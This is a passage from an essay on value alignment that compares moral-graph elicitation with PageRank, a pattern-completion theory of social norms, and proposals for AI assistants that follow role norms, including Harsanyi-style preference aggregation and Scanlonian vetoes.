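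This is close to McDowell's view that people's values show in what they notice. McDowell would add that no list of things to notice tells anyone how to respond to them, since someone still has to judge whether a particular reply respects the girl's autonomy. Klingefjord and colleagues could answer that the list doesn't have to be complete as long as it guides a rater better than "be helpful" does, which it probably would.

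The participants then read short stories, also written by GPT-4, in which someone stops choosing by one value and starts choosing by another. They said whether the person in the story had become wiser. Where a majority agreed, the researchers drew a link from the first value to the second. This produced a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 links. To find the winning values, they used PageRank, an algorithm that Google developed for ranking web pages. Each value *v* gets a score

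$$r(v) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d \sum_{u \to v} \frac{r(u)}{L(u)}$$

where *N* is the number of values, the sum covers every value *u* with a link to *v*, *L*(*u*) is the number of links leaving *u*, and *d* is usually 0.85. A value with no outgoing links shares its score equally among all of them.

Suppose people judge that A is wiser than B, that A is wiser than C and that D is wiser than A. A simple count would put A first, because two judgements favour A and only one favours D. PageRank gives B and C 0.13 each, A 0.34 and D 0.41, because D also benefits from the judgements that favoured A. Klingefjord and colleagues hoped that this would identify expertise without anyone naming the experts in advance. In the trial, a value called "Informed Autonomy" rose to the top under PageRank as more people took part, but slipped slightly in the count of direct votes. It was the most common value among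 participants who mentioned having had or considered an abortion. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because there were only 60 such conversations and the value came up in about 13 of them.

After the trial, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their own value ended up in a fair position. These figures measure what people thought of the process and don't show that the values at the top were wiser. The researchers wrote their instructions so that the stories would make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they admit that GPT-4's biases may have influenced the results. A stricter test would also show people the opposite story, in which the character moves from the supposedly wiser value to the other one. If many participants approved of both stories, the links would be weak evidence that one value is wiser than the other.

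Participants also said that the interview had made it clearer to them what mattered. Taylor's work suggests some caution about these reports, because Elena would have said that she understood herself better whether her friend had given her an insight or a flattering excuse.

When participants saw cards written for all three requests, they approved of a card for their own request 38.2% of the time and a card for a different request 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values carry over to new situations. But the rates might also be similar because the cards are so general that they hardly depend on the situation, which would undermine the claim that they are fine-grained.

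The method restores some of the self-understanding that preferences leave out, but less of the role of community. Participants worked alone for about 15 minutes and never argued with each other. In Taylor's terms, the graph records where opinions converge rather than meanings that people hold in common. Klingefjord and colleagues also say they have no solution for conflicts that are basically about power, and that the method still needs testing outside the United States. They had not yet tested a model trained on the graph. A year later, Edelman and colleagues still described thick models as "mostly theoretical".

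### "What does a person such as I do?"

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) starts with how people live together when they value different things, whereas the previous two proposals start with things that people value. The researchers, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, doubt that alignment is the right aim, because societies manage without a shared goal. People have ways of preventing and settling conflicts, including a shared sense of what is appropriate. Because what is appropriate depends on the setting, the researchers think an AI system that helps people write comedy should behave differently from one that answers customers' complaints.

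*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) explains human conduct without assuming any reward or utility. It treats each person as having something like a language model in their brain. When people act, they complete a pattern, in effect answering the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" On this account, Ruth can turn down wine at lunch with a client without having a value for wine, because she has been to such lunches and heard about others, and people usually decline.

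They define a norm in steps. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because of precedent. A sanction is anything that conveys approval or disapproval, from a smile to a prison sentence. A behaviour is a norm when sanctions encourage it and the sanctioning is itself a convention across a large group of strangers. People can state some norms as rules, such as laws, but can't precisely state others, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, even though they notice when anyone gets it wrong. Knowledge of these unstated norms has a lot in common with what Collins called collective tacit knowledge.

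Like shard theory, this account makes behaviour depend on context. But Pope and Turner begin with a baby who tastes the sugar in juice, while Leibo and colleagues begin with an adult who has absorbed a culture, and say little about how the adult absorbed it. Their account therefore explains etiquette easily, where the juice example is least helpful. It is less useful for explaining why a child copies her grandmother and not a stranger, which shard theorists could try to explain through reward.

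The theory also fits recent AI systems well. In 2016, safety researchers worried about how to write a reward function for a cleaning robot that should throw away candy wrappers but keep stray phones. An operator can simply tell a robot controlled by a language model to act as a human cleaner would, since the model has learned from text that people want their phones back.

Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect people, but argue that pattern completion can explain the same effects more simply, because researchers don't have to choose numbers for what people like. Whether this is simpler is debatable, since a large language model contains billions of numbers, even if nobody chose them by hand. It may also be possible to describe almost any action as completing some pattern, much as Ruth's table could fit any set of choices. Leibo and colleagues support the theory mainly by using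 it to explain known features of norms, such as how quickly they can change and how much they differ between societies. Correct predictions about which norms people will adopt in an unfamiliar setting would be stronger evidence.

A common objection to theories like this is that they treat people as conformists. The paper's reply is that most people belong to several communities and work out in each situation what kind of person to be. People can also change norms, either gradually or through deliberate acts such as court decisions. This explains how people can depart from convention, but it doesn't help the teacher who already knows what teachers at her school do and still wonders whether drilling students for an exam is really teaching.

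The theory does give reasons a social role that they lack in shard theory. Leibo and colleagues treat rationality as a norm, so being rational means meeting a community's standards for justifying what one says and does. This explains why some disciplines insist on logical argument while others accept a narrative. But the village that enjoys cruel jokes is as much a problem for this view as it was for Rouse's. Leibo and colleagues know that norms can keep bad behaviour going, and they judge norms partly by whether they help people live together and flourish. But the villagers may get along very well, except for the people they joke about. This standard also goes beyond approval, so it needs its own defence.

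### What would a good assistant do?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who drew up the list of preferentist theses, want AI systems to follow the norms of their social roles. A system with a narrow job should meet the standards for that job, and a general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. They suggest that a good assistant doesn't presume to know what someone wants. It helps people understand the options in a hard choice without pretending to know which is best. It lets people change their values but doesn't manipulate them, and it may refuse to help them harm others. These standards, like those of MacIntyre's practices, are separate from user satisfaction, so a user can be completely satisfied with an assistant that has done its job badly.

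They argue that developers already do something like this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the people who compare two answers usually judge which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which they would personally enjoy, so their choices are evidence about a standard. This seems right, but Agre's warning about loose technical terms applies. If the usual method already counts as alignment with norms, calling it that changes nothing, and the proposal makes a difference only if it changes who sets the standards or how they are set.

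Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the standards. The main alternative is to add up everyone's preferences. The economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known argument for this in 1955. Suppose that every person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, that an AI system does too, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. With some further assumptions, its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

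$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a chatbot that could write copyrighted stories for its users. Suppose nine users would each gain 1 from this and the author would lose 5. With equal weights, the total is 9 − 5 = +4, which favours writing the stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the author could have a veto instead. They appeal to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who held that people should live by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. They also suggest that developers collecting judgements about abusive language might give more weight to the people it targets, partly because those people often know more about the harm it does.

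This restores reasons as well as shared norms, because the author can explain why she objects instead of just adding a −5 to the total. It requires less formal machinery than Grietzer's rule, but developers still have to turn what people agree on into training data. Only parts of the proposal have been tried. Developers already train chatbots on judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. In one project, members of the public proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot, but the results included "The AI should be fun", which gives developers little guidance.

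The biggest problem is that people rarely negotiate as equals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that many social norms are oppressive. For example, a company could decide that a good customer-service chatbot is one that makes it hard to cancel a subscription. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that this norm fails their test because customers would never agree to it. But the company may not ask its customers, and its engineers would then have to guess what they would accept. Edelman and colleagues describe research on AI systems that make this kind of guess by simulating a bargain between the people affected. Simulated customers can raise only the objections that the model predicts, so the simulation may miss a real customer's objection that the engineers had misunderstood what she was paying for.
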